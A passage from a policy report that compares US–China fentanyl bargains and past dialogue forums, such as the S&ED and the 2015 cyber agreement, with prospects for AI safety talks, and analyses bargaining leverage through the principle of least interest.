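| US delays a tariff increase, December 2018 | Published tariff rates | At once; Trump did so after five months |
| China bans all fentanyl-type drugs, May 2019 | Published rule; seizures of direct shipments | Only by a public repeal; China kept the ban |
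| US delists the police institute, November 2023 | Published rule | Within days, by a majority vote of a committee |
| China resumes police cooperation, November 2023 | Official statements and a few joint cases | Within a day, as in August 2022 |
| US halves the fentanyl tariff, November 2025 | Published tariff rates | At once, until the Supreme Court ruling |
| China requires licences for 13 chemicals, November 2025 | Published list, but few figures on refused licences | The list by a new notice; enforcement quietly at any time |

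American concessions were easy to verify and easy to withdraw. The committee that runs the Entity List needs a unanimous vote to remove an organisation but only a majority to add one, and it does not have to consult the public first. A Chinese official would therefore have been right to see the delisting as provisional.

China's rules have held up better than America's tariff promises. But rules about chemicals matter only if inspectors, police and courts enforce them, and most of that enforcement happens out of public view. Liu wants Congress to count refused licences, seizures, prosecutions, closed firms, deleted advertisements and blocked payments. China claims more than a hundred exchanges of information since 2024, but Washington has published too little about the working group for anyone to judge what those exchanges achieved.

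Enforcement can also take years to become visible. In August 2026 a court in Wuhan sentenced a father and son to prison for illegally selling 123 batches of controlled stimulants. American drug agents had passed on the tip in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). A negotiator who judged the 2023 bargain after its first year would have missed that result.

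### Whether the controls saved lives

Researchers at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research institute, estimated that China's 2019 fentanyl ban temporarily raised American street prices, which cut fentanyl deaths by up to 25 percent for three to five months. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's 2019 fentanyl embargo led to drop in US overdoses, study finds* (2025), the ban prevented at most 947 deaths, in a year when fentanyl killed roughly 34,000 people. The effect faded as supply moved through Mexico.

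The same researchers found that Beijing's suspension of cooperation in 2022 had no significant effect on fentanyl supply or use. If they are right, Washington gave up the Xinjiang listing to end a suspension that was doing little measurable harm. The deal could still have made sense, because the Americans wanted new controls on precursors as well as a return to the old arrangement. But the finding suggests that they gave up the listing more in the hope of future help than to stop a present harm.

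Overdose deaths began falling sharply in mid-2023. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, used US and Canadian government data and Reddit posts to argue that the trade had suffered a major disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". The purity of fentanyl powder seized by American agents fell from about 25 percent in 2023 to 11 percent by the end of 2024. The share of Reddit posts about fentanyl that mentioned a shortage rose by roughly 1,400 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*.

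Canada was a useful comparison because its drug policies are quite different from America's but its traffickers also buy precursors from China. Deaths there began to fall at about the same time as in the United States. Jonathan Caulkins of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked on the study, told the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the parallel was "really striking". The University of Maryland went further than the study, which had said "possibly", and announced that Chinese restrictions on precursors were the most likely reason fentanyl had become scarcer.

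*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, September 2026) undermined part of this evidence by comparing the same national purity figures with deaths in four American regions. If purity drives deaths, the two should rise together as well as fall together. Between July 2022 and September 2023 reported purity doubled, from 12.8 to 25.8 percent, but deaths rose only in the West, by 9 percent. They fell by 15 percent in the South, 20 percent in the Northeast and 45 percent in the Midwest.

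In the following year purity and deaths fell together in every region. Dasgupta and colleagues then removed the long-term trend from both series to see whether unexpected monthly changes in purity went with unexpected changes in deaths. During the decline they found a statistically significant link only in the Northeast and Midwest.

They also tested inflation and consumer confidence, two economic measures that could not plausibly drive overdoses from month to month. Before any correction for trends, both followed overdose deaths more closely than purity did. The original study reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the correlation for inflation was 0.63. Many things rose during the pandemic and fell after it, so a correlation over this period is weak evidence of a cause.

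The purity figures may be misleading as well. In 2023 and 2024 the US Drug Enforcement Administration told its laboratories to focus on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer. Some of the apparent rise and fall in purity could therefore reflect a change in which seizures the laboratories tested.

Dasgupta and colleagues had only 12 to 15 monthly figures for each period and read the purity numbers off a published graph. They accept that local changes in supply may have mattered. Other work, including *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, which tested patients instead of police seizures, also points to weaker drugs on the street. The Dasgupta study casts doubt on the purity argument but does not rule out a disruption in supply.

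Even if supply did shrink, the Woodside deal is an awkward explanation, because the decline began while Beijing's suspension was still in force. Prescott replies that the summit completed months of quiet diplomacy that had already begun to produce results. American prosecutors had also charged three Chinese chemical companies in June 2023, and American drug agents thought that some Chinese suppliers had grown wary of selling controlled precursors abroad. Fear of prosecution may explain part of the decline that the two governments credit to their agreement.

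Liu thinks Chinese controls plausibly contributed, alongside better treatment, wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone and changes among the cartels. The evidence supports her caution, since the 2019 ban probably had only a brief effect and nobody has shown how much the later controls achieved.

### What an AI bargain would take from this

The fentanyl case shows that a bargain can restart talks when appeals to shared interest fail. American appeals in 2022 did not persuade Beijing, but once Washington offered a delisting, the presidents could announce a result at their summit. The police contacts that followed were useful and outlasted the tariff. If the AI dialogue stalled, a similar concession might be the quickest way to revive it.

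But each concession led Beijing to expect more for its next round of help. Washington gave a delisting in 2023 and a tariff cut in 2025, and Beijing had no reason to offer new help in between without getting something in return. The Chinese scholar Zha, in *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations*, describes drug control moving from "low politics", handled by specialist agencies, to "high politics" between the two governments. AI specialists in both countries would have good reason to avoid the same shift. If Beijing asked for something in return for AI cooperation, a concession on chips would be the obvious request, and Mills's question about Huawei would no longer be hypothetical.

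Trump also created the concession he later made, imposing a 20 percent tariff and then halving it in return for Chinese fentanyl controls. Either government could do the same with AI, for example by restricting a product or a research exchange so that it could later trade the restriction away. Neither side would get safer models from that, and the restrictions might outlast the bargain.

The harder problem is knowing whether the other side has done what it promised. A chemical has a fixed structure, so a regulator can add it to a public list, and Chinese and American laboratories should agree on what a sample contains.

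Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities has no such fixed object. Testers might reach opposite conclusions about the danger depending on whether they ask a model to plan a cyberattack ten times or ten thousand times, and with or without special tools. Both governments could truthfully say they had tested their most advanced models and mean very different things. A company can also change a model the day after the test.

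China solved part of this problem for drugs in 2019 by banning a whole family of molecules instead of listing them one by one. A comparable rule for AI might cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a threshold set this year may miss dangerous models next year.

Proof of enforcement is also riskier to share for AI than for fentanyl. Chinese police can announce 21 arrests without telling anyone how to make the drug, but a government that published enough detail to show that its AI tests were serious might give criminals a working method of attack. Each side would be tempted to report a safe, countable figure, such as the number of models it had tested. That number would be as easy to publish as a list of 13 chemicals and would be even weaker evidence of enforcement.

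The effects of an AI bargain would also be harder to measure than those of China's fentanyl controls. American officials record fentanyl deaths every month, and researchers have years of seizure data and a comparison country, yet they still disagree about whether the controls worked. Serious AI accidents are much rarer, so a year without one could mean that both governments had kept their promises, or that neither had done anything and they had been lucky.

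## How US–China dialogue forums were built and why they lapsed

Two issues can be linked on purpose through a bargain, such as the fentanyl deal, or by sharing a forum, where the same officials discuss both at the same meetings. Anything that stops those meetings also stops work on every issue on the agenda.

Governments accept this risk because small, separate talks have trouble getting decisions made. Suppose engineers from two AI agencies want to agree on how to report accidents. They need permission from ministries that have other priorities and no deadline. If the same question is on the agenda of a yearly meeting between a vice premier and a cabinet secretary, officials in both capitals have to prepare an answer before their bosses meet. A longer agenda makes it easier to justify the bosses' time, but a cancellation then halts more work.

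Washington and Beijing built dialogue forums between 2006 and 2016, let them lapse within about two years, and began again on a smaller scale in 2023. The AI talks now take place in the latest of these forums.

### Paulson's dialogue and its successor

By the mid-2000s American and Chinese officials met constantly but decided little. Henry Paulson, Treasury Secretary under George W. Bush, later wrote that dealings with China had become mired in "perhaps a hundred diffuse low-level exchanges", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015). Each American department lobbied its Chinese counterpart for changes that the counterpart often had no power to make alone.

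Bush and President Hu Jintao launched the Strategic Economic Dialogue (SED) in 2006 to get around this. It met five times between December 2006 and December 2008. Paulson led the American side, opposite Vice Premier Wu Yi and later Vice Premier Wang Qishan. Chinese protocol ranks an American cabinet secretary with a minister, so regular access to a vice premier, who could give orders to several ministries, was valuable. The Americans pressed for faster currency reform, wider access for their companies and an end to restrictions on US beef. In June 2008 the two sides began negotiating a treaty to protect each other's investors.

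In April 2009 Barack Obama and Hu expanded the forum into the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), adding a foreign policy track under the Secretary of State. The chairs served as the presidents' special representatives, with authority to coordinate other agencies. Dennis Wilder (2009), in *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue*, argued that the two countries needed such a forum because presidential summits were too rare and short to cover strategic questions in depth.

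The S&ED held eight rounds, from July 2009 in Washington to June 2016 in Beijing, and kept growing. At the first round, 12 American cabinet officials and agency heads met 15 Chinese ministers, vice ministers and agency heads. In June 2015, China sent about 400 officials, including 13 ministers and 40 vice ministers.

The forum continued through several serious quarrels. In January 2010 Beijing suspended military exchanges over an arms sale to Taiwan, but it still hosted more than 200 American officials for the second round that May. *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue*, a paper on the National University of Singapore's website, credited the meeting with putting relations back on track after a difficult start to the year. It also recorded that Beijing failed to get Washington to recognise it as a market economy or to loosen controls on exports with possible military uses.

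Cyber theft was a sharper test. The two governments held the first meeting of a Cyber Working Group alongside the fifth round of the S&ED in July 2013 (Glaser 2013, *Sizing Each Other Up at Sunnylands*). Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had just made an already contentious subject worse. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. China suspended the working group at once but still took part in the sixth round of the larger S&ED seven weeks later.

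The S&ED's size may have protected it until 2017, when a new American president scrapped it. Pei (2013) had written in *US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Needs More Substance* that scrapping it was "unthinkable" because both countries would lose so much face.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

At the June 2015 round, then Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew complained openly about government-sponsored theft from companies, and Obama raised the issue with the Chinese delegation. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that China had made any specific commitment in reply.

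Beijing shifted its position three months later, under more pressure. Obama's officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, and on 16 September he called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". Xi was due in Washington the following week for a state visit. China had already sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate, and on 25 September the presidents announced an agreement. The threat of sanctions and the fixed summit date had produced a deal after an earlier meeting of several hundred officials had failed to do so.

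Each government promised to respond promptly when the other asked for information about malicious cyber activity or help with it. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and well each side had responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The presidents also agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces, because neither side wanted to give it up.

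The ban therefore depended on what a government knew and intended. If Chinese hackers copied the design of a jet engine, Washington would have to show that Beijing had ordered the theft or known of it, and that the purpose was to help a company rather than the air force. Kimmel, the former diplomat who surveyed experts on AI talks, calls the agreement unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. The agreement included no inspectors or penalties. If China broke it, Washington could only return to the sanctions it had threatened beforehand.

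Early measurements showed a steep fall in suspected Chinese hacking. The security company FireEye had counted 262 break-ins by 72 suspected China-based groups since early 2013, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016). FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that FireEye saw only 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, compared with about 60 to 70 groups its analysts had tracked in 2013. Breaches had fallen by 90 percent in two years. American security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

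But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists several possible causes: Xi's military reforms, which brought hacking under tighter central control; public exposure of Chinese operations in 2013; and American indictments and sanctions. It judges that the agreement itself made only a small difference. Adam Segal warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2016) that the figures did not prove the deal was working. John Carlin, the Justice Department official who oversaw the campaign against Chinese economic espionage, emphasised the 2014 indictment, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

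The comparison between 13 groups and 60 or 70 is also rough, because 13 is the number FireEye caught breaking in during nine months, while 60 or 70 is the number its analysts were following in 2013. FireEye could see only the networks it had access to, so it could not easily tell hackers who had become more careful from hackers who had stopped.

American officials lost confidence in the promise within about three years. The two governments reaffirmed it in October 2017, but in November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the promise's limits. In December, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, allegedly in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations.

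The hackers in the new case allegedly worked with a civilian intelligence service, while those charged in 2014 were soldiers, so the military reforms that FireEye credited with restraining Chinese hackers would not have restrained this group. By then, the officials who were supposed to review each other's responses had also stopped meeting. Washington had begun imposing tariffs in July 2018, partly because of technology theft. Beijing had made its promise in order to avoid punishment, so it probably had less reason to keep it once the tariffs began.

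Under the 2015 agreement, outsiders could have checked whether and how quickly each government answered the other's requests for help, if officials had published the number of requests and the response times. AI alerts could work the same way, as long as they do not depend on establishing intent. A promise not to "knowingly" allow AI agents to attack each other would repeat the part of the 2015 agreement that failed.

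### Whether the meetings became an end in themselves

Critics of the S&ED had long said that it produced more ceremony than results. In The Diplomat's *Declining Utility* (2014), Jean-Marc Blanchard and Maya Horin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University counted more than a hundred agenda issues and several hundred participants, too many for a real exchange. China had repeatedly promised to protect intellectual property, open its service industries and depend less on exports. Blanchard and Horin feared that repeated meetings without change would make officials more cynical about each other. The economist Stephen Roach described one round as a series of speeches and scripted talking points. By 2016, both Chinese and American analysts wanted an overhaul, and they told the South China Morning Post's *Building a better table* that the meetings had too many bureaucrats with too little power.

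The investment treaty negotiations are an example of what the critics had in mind. The two governments opened them in June 2008, then paused them until Washington had a new model treaty in 2012. In 2013 China agreed to open every industry to American investors except those on a published list of exceptions. In 2014 the two sides said they would settle the main text by the end of the year, but they missed the date. They exchanged first drafts of the lists of exceptions in June 2015 and promised better ones by September. Each round ended with an announcement of progress, but the two sides never signed a treaty, and by 2016 the talks had not changed the rules for investors.

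Defenders answered that the meetings were only the visible part of the dialogue. Nathan Sheets, a senior Treasury official at the time, called the S&ED "not an event, but rather a mechanism" that relied on daily contact between the two governments. *G2 or Chimerica* (2013), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, also argued that critics underrated such dialogues. Even Blanchard and Horin accepted that the S&ED had brought together ministries that would not otherwise have met and had led to a separate dialogue on security.

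The largest piece of evidence in defence of the dialogues is the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021), which traced nearly 1,000 commitments the two countries made between 2010 and 2016 and found that China had kept the vast majority. It credited the talks with helping to steady the world economy after the 2008 financial crisis, and with joint work on climate change, the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, wildlife trafficking and nuclear waste. This was a sympathetic audit, because its director, Susan Thornton, had been a senior American diplomat dealing with China, and both sponsoring organisations favour dialogue.

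Its main finding is still probably right, but it does not refute the critics. The seven rounds produced nearly 1,000 commitments, or about 140 a round. Officials filling a list that long will include many things they already intend to do, such as holding a workshop or sharing data, and governments usually keep easy promises. In a count of promises kept, a workshop has the same weight as opening an industry to foreign competition. The Congressional Research Service noted that the yearly fact sheets often repeated earlier promises and did not always include an assessment of whether China had carried them out.

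The S&ED was good at authorizing and setting dates for work that neither bureaucracy opposed. It did much less when one government had to give up something valuable. Much of the useful work on AI accidents, such as exchanging contact lists or comparing model testing methods, is of the easier kind.

Kimmel also suspects that either government may want to hold AI talks without doing anything in them, because a dialogue fills out a thin list of summit results, makes a country look responsible and can delay binding rules. One protection is to publish what each side promised last time and what it has done since, which the S&ED rarely did.

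### From four dialogues to none

Trump and Xi met at Trump's Florida resort in April 2017 and replaced the S&ED with four dialogues, each for a different group of ministers. The dialogues covered diplomacy and security, economics, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and social and cultural ties. This division answered the complaint that the S&ED combined too many subjects. Over the next month, the two governments announced early trade results on beef, biotechnology, credit ratings and electronic payments. But the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Issues* (2017) recorded no progress on trade from the new economic dialogue itself. In August, the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into how China acquired American technology, which led to the first tariffs of the trade war in July 2018.

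Each of the four dialogues met in 2017, but only the one on diplomacy and security met again, in November 2018. Several of Trump's advisers, including Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, had opposed continuing the S&ED, and the administration suspected that Beijing used long discussions as cover while it grew stronger. Splitting the S&ED into four did not help, because Washington objected to holding such talks at all.

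The Biden administration was wary too. In March 2021 Blinken and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Yang Jiechi, then China's top diplomat, and Wang Yi in Anchorage, Alaska. Washington had announced sanctions on Chinese officials over Hong Kong just before the meeting. The opening remarks were meant to last a few minutes but became more than an hour of mutual accusation in front of reporters. Chinese officials called the meeting a high-level strategic dialogue, which would have implied a series, but Blinken had already told Congress that it was not one.

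Two years later Biden's officials began setting up forums again, this time as separate, narrower groups. In August 2023 Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, agreed to a working group on commercial disputes. In September Yellen and He Lifeng set up one on the economy and one on finance. These groups had short agendas and mid-level chairs who reported to a cabinet secretary or vice premier.

| Forum | Sessions | Leaders | Main results | How it ended |
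|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Economic Dialogue | 5, December 2006 to December 2008 | Paulson; Wu Yi, then Wang Qishan | Opened investment treaty negotiations | Obama and Hu enlarged it |
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue | 8, July 2009 to June 2016 | Secretaries of State and the Treasury; a state councillor and a vice premier | Nearly 1,000 commitments from 2010 to 2016, but no investment treaty | Trump replaced it |
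| Four dialogues of 2017 | 5 in all, June 2017 to November 2018 | Various cabinet secretaries and senior Chinese officials | Reaffirmed the 2015 cyber promise; little on trade | Lapsed during the trade war |
| Alaska meeting | 1, March 2021 | Blinken and Sullivan; Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi | No joint statement | Washington planned no series |
| Working groups on commerce, the economy and finance | Several, from autumn 2023 to the end of 2024 | Yellen and Raimondo; He Lifeng and Commerce Minister Wang Wentao | Contacts for financial emergencies | Biden left office, and tariff talks took their place |

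One clear advantage of small, separate groups is that one can stop without disrupting the others. When China suspended arms control talks in July 2024, the economic and financial groups kept meeting. But separation doesn't protect the groups from a government that wants to cut off many of them at once. In August 2022, Beijing used a single announcement to close eight channels run by several ministries.

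China closed particular talks in 2010, 2014, 2022 and 2024, but the big forums ended because an American administration decided they were a waste of time.

### AI beside tariffs and soybeans

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng run the AI dialogue through a channel that began as a response to a tariff emergency, rather than as a continuation of the S&ED or the working groups. In April 2025 American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs reached 125 percent. The two men met in Geneva in May to bring them down, and four more times by the end of October. When China announced new controls on rare earths that month and Trump threatened another 100 percent tariff, they met again about two weeks later. The channel has been busiest when trade relations were worst, but it has not been tested in a crisis over Taiwan.

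AI became part of it in 2026. The session on 20 September lasted about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, and Li Chenggang, China's international trade representative, also took part, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Bessent afterwards called it a success "on trade and AI". The agenda also covered possible tariff cuts and supplies of rare earth magnets. Bessent and He met alone for part of the session, and the Chinese delegation did not speak to reporters.

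This arrangement has the practical advantages that Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and that expiring tariff truces keep bringing them together. Wilder wanted a regular forum in 2009 because leaders met too seldom, but in 2026 they have been meeting so often that the trade channel mainly prepares their summits. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that Bessent has boasted of the record number of visits. An official who wants a decision on AI alerts therefore has a summit deadline every month or two. That pace will surely not last. If the presidents meet only once or twice in 2027, the AI talks will depend much more on how often Bessent and He choose to meet.

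AI officials could meet alongside two standing bodies, the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment, if both meet on a schedule. The Board of Trade is negotiating the tariff cuts, and The Straits Times reported that the Board of Investment will discuss American companies' access to the Chinese market and more predictable treatment for Chinese companies. Greer's plan for the Board of Trade is also a modest example of compartmentalization inside trade policy, because he wants to identify "non-sensitive" goods that the two governments can handle apart from future trade measures. After the May summit, Washington asked the public for comments on the Board of Trade. Kimmel suggests doing the same for AI, since most of the expertise is in laboratories and universities.

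The drawbacks come from the same calendar. The September summit extended the tariff truce by only two months, to January 2027 (China Briefing, *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington*, 2026). In a video call in early November, Greer urged He to fully carry out China's promises on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, and China complained about American trade restrictions (Sedensky, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, 2026). None of this concerned AI, but if the truce fails and He refuses to travel, the AI dialogue will lose its meeting too, even though neither government will have decided to suspend it.

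Even when the meetings take place, AI competes for time with matters that have clear financial stakes. Farmers and importers will notice if Bessent comes home without soybean orders or tariff cuts, but hardly anyone will notice if he postpones a discussion of how to test AI models. Trade negotiators are also used to making one item depend on another. A Chinese official could offer to settle the alert system once Washington confirms the tariff cuts, and they would consider this normal bargaining.

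Another difficulty is that Bessent covers several subjects. In one interview after the Shenzhen summit, he spoke for the administration on military AI, chip rules and tariffs, although the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. AsiaOne reported that he had earlier voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the subject, then played them down. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips among the disputes the presidents had left unresolved. Before the New York session, Kimmel had advised keeping export controls in the economic channels, away from AI safety. Once AI safety moved into the economic channel as well, that separation depended on the same few people keeping the two subjects apart.

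### Other homes for the talks

The foreign ministries ran the 2024 Geneva meeting and could run the dialogue again. Diplomats deal with crises every day, and they could connect a warning about a runaway AI agent with other events that week. But Chinese diplomats have often carried out policy that others made. Blanchard and Horin complained in 2014 that even the foreign minister and the state councillor above him lacked real authority over China's foreign policy. Wang Yi, who joined the Politburo in 2022, has more influence than his predecessors did, but his ministry announced the 2022 closures and treats dialogue as a measure of the whole relationship.

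Some AI talks belong with the two militaries, because they would have to carry out any promise to keep humans in charge of weapons. Military channels would suit the other talks poorly. China suspended military contacts in 2010 and 2022 and refused to hold defence ministers' calls between summits, and a warning about a civilian program out of control in a hospital network would sound more alarming if it came from a general.

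Technical agencies would understand the subject best. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. China divides the work among several bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online services, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the Americans would first have to find out which one to contact. Technical talks attract little attention, so governments are less tempted to cancel them. NASA, for example, was able to exchange orbital data with China for spacecraft at Mars under a law that forbade most contact. But the agencies would have the same problem Paulson had, because neither side's could order a company or another ministry to do anything, and Congress could cut off the American side's funding, as it did with NASA.

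In August 2024, members of the US–China financial working group exchanged lists of the officials at each regulator to contact if a bank failure or market panic threatened both countries. The arrangement combined the authority of Yellen and He Lifeng, who were senior enough to approve it, with the knowledge of the regulators who would use it. Bessent and He could approve a similar list for AI at their next meeting and leave the calls to officials who would still be in their jobs if the tariff talks broke down.

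## How the side that wants talks less gains leverage

Both governments could easily draw up a list of emergency contacts for AI. But if one government wants the list much more than the other does, the less eager one can ask for something in return and later threaten to stop answering.

The sociologist Willard Waller called this the principle of least interest in *The Family: A Dynamic Interpretation* (1938). Writing about couples, he argued that the partner who gets less from a relationship has more power over it, because that partner has little to lose by ending it and can make the other give way by threatening to leave.

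Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made a similar argument about governments in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). When two countries depend on each other unequally, the one that would lose less from a break can use the difference as a source of power. They distinguished a country's sensitivity, which is how much a break hurts at first, from its vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts after the government has looked for substitutes. If two countries import the same share of their oil, the one that can turn to its own wells is less vulnerable. If Beijing stopped warning Washington about AI accidents, American officials would feel the loss at once, but their vulnerability would depend on what they could still learn from intelligence agencies, companies and Track II contacts.

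### A bargain worth 14

Suppose AI talks are worth 10 units to one government and 4 to the other, and that without talks both get nothing. If they split the total gain of 14 equally, each ends up with 7, so the government that values the talks more gives the other concessions worth 3. The concessions could be a tariff cut, a delayed arms sale or a milder statement about Taiwan. Under an equal split, they are worth half the difference between the two values, so neither side concedes anything if the talks are worth the same to both.

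An equal split is only one possible outcome, because any payment from 0 to 9 would leave both governments better off than having no talks. The less eager government would still gain 4 if it received nothing, and the eager one would still gain 1 if it paid 9. The size of the payment depends largely on which government can convince the other that it is willing to go without talks.

The less eager government therefore has a reason to pretend to care even less than it does. The table shows the result if the more eager government is fooled and the two still split the apparent gain equally.

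| What the less eager side says the talks are worth to it | Payment by the eager side | Eager side's gain | Less eager side's real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the truth) | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| −6 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| −12 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

A negative value means the government says the talks would harm it, for example by making it look weak at home. Exaggeration helps the less eager side until the last row, where the eager side would have to concede 11 for talks it values at 10, so it gives up.

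The eager side can bluff too. If it says the talks are worth only 2 to it, and the other side says it would lose 4 from them, the talks look like a net loss, so they don't happen and both governments lose their share of the 14. Better bargaining rules cannot fully solve this problem. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, without outside money, no set of rules can ensure that every worthwhile deal goes through if each side alone knows what a deal is worth to it and there is a real chance that no deal is worth making.

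When one side wants the talks more, the other can also punish it by suspending them, while losing less itself. In the example, the less eager government loses 4 by cancelling the talks, and the other loses 10. If the talks were worth 7 to each, both would lose the same amount. This may partly explain which talks Beijing chose to suspend in August 2022.

### Washington asks, 2021 to 2024

AI followed the same pattern as climate at first. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's May 2026 podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Biden's officials "pushed hard" to get AI onto the presidents' agenda. By his account, Beijing was unhappy about export controls and rebuffed them. It agreed once it saw that the world expected the two strongest AI powers to show leadership and that taking part had little downside. Gewirtz was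 describing his own side's diplomacy, but his account is not flattering to it.

Washington's efforts led to a meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the main economic planning agency, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). Four of those six bodies deal with technology or the economy, so Singer's description of the Chinese as foreign-policy specialists is a little too simple. But their leader, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Some Americans complained privately that diplomats and general policy officials dominated the Chinese side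 and did not seriously discuss the most advanced models, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026).

The agendas were just as far apart. The Americans explained how they manage AI risks and raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC". According to China's own account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China’s readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, the Chinese said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI and protested American restrictions on their industry. The Diplomat noted that Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese goods the same day, including a quadrupling of the duty on electric vehicles.

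Washington rejected a trade of chips for safety in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Beijing, the less eager side, came to the talks anyway because they were worth something to it. A Carnegie researcher told Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power, and it could do that simply by attending. It could still exploit its position by offering very little at the talks.

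The Americans were not offering much either. One official said beforehand that they wanted an exchange of views and no joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024). CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, which covers the same briefing, quotes an official who ruled out any technical collaboration. Washington wanted a meeting more than Beijing did, but it is less clear whether Washington wanted a working relationship.

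### Why no second round followed

Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in late August 2024 to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The Chinese account, which China Daily carried, reported this in the same sentence as an agreement to arrange a call between the theatre commanders. The commanders spoke about two weeks later, but the AI officials never met again under Biden.

Neither government has explained why. Beijing had failed to get what it wanted on chips and had already received most of the credit for taking part. Washington had been disappointed by the first round, and a few months later it held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. The American election was close, and a Chinese official could reasonably have doubted that Trump would honour anything Biden's team agreed. An RSIS commentary (2024) had warned a week after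 Geneva that he might suspend the talks. Any of these would explain a delay. The commanders' call suggests that officials could have found a date if both governments had wanted one enough.

Washington did get one thing it had asked for. The State Department had been pressing China to match the American pledge that only humans would decide on using nuclear weapons, and Xi agreed to a version of it in Lima that November, with no visible American concession in return. An accidental nuclear launch would be about equally disastrous for both countries, so Beijing had little basis for presenting its agreement as a favour.

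### Neither side asks in 2025

After Trump returned to office, the United States lost interest in AI safety talks. Gewirtz recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance and other officials openly mocked AI safety, which made a dialogue impossible. According to Geopolitechs, the two governments' dealings over AI in this period were mostly about chips and computing power.

Being less eager for talks gives a government leverage only when the other side wants them, and in 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have wanted AI talks very much. There is little public sign that Beijing started asking for talks, which would have let Washington demand something in return. Chinese experts kept meeting Americans in Track II, but their government seemed content to wait.

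### How Mythos and the July incidents changed demand

American interest revived in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a small number of trusted users. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and may have been able to turn them quickly into working attacks. Gewirtz traced the administration's change of mind directly to Anthropic's briefings about the model. On 24 April a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. Two weeks later, when a reporter asked about plans for a dialogue, China's foreign ministry spokesman said he had no information. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, in the same ChinaTalk conversation, said he thought the American side was pushing the subject but stressed that he had no inside knowledge.

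Mythos gave Washington a reason to care about China's precautions as well as its own. In spring 2026 most estimates put Chinese models six to twelve months behind the best American ones, so Chinese companies could be expected to have something similar within about a year. If they released it freely, criminal groups anywhere could use it. The Trump administration also used export controls to take Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, off the market for weeks, but exempted freely downloadable Chinese models from its own checks, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington research institute. Restraining American companies in this way increased Washington's need for Beijing to restrain Chinese ones.

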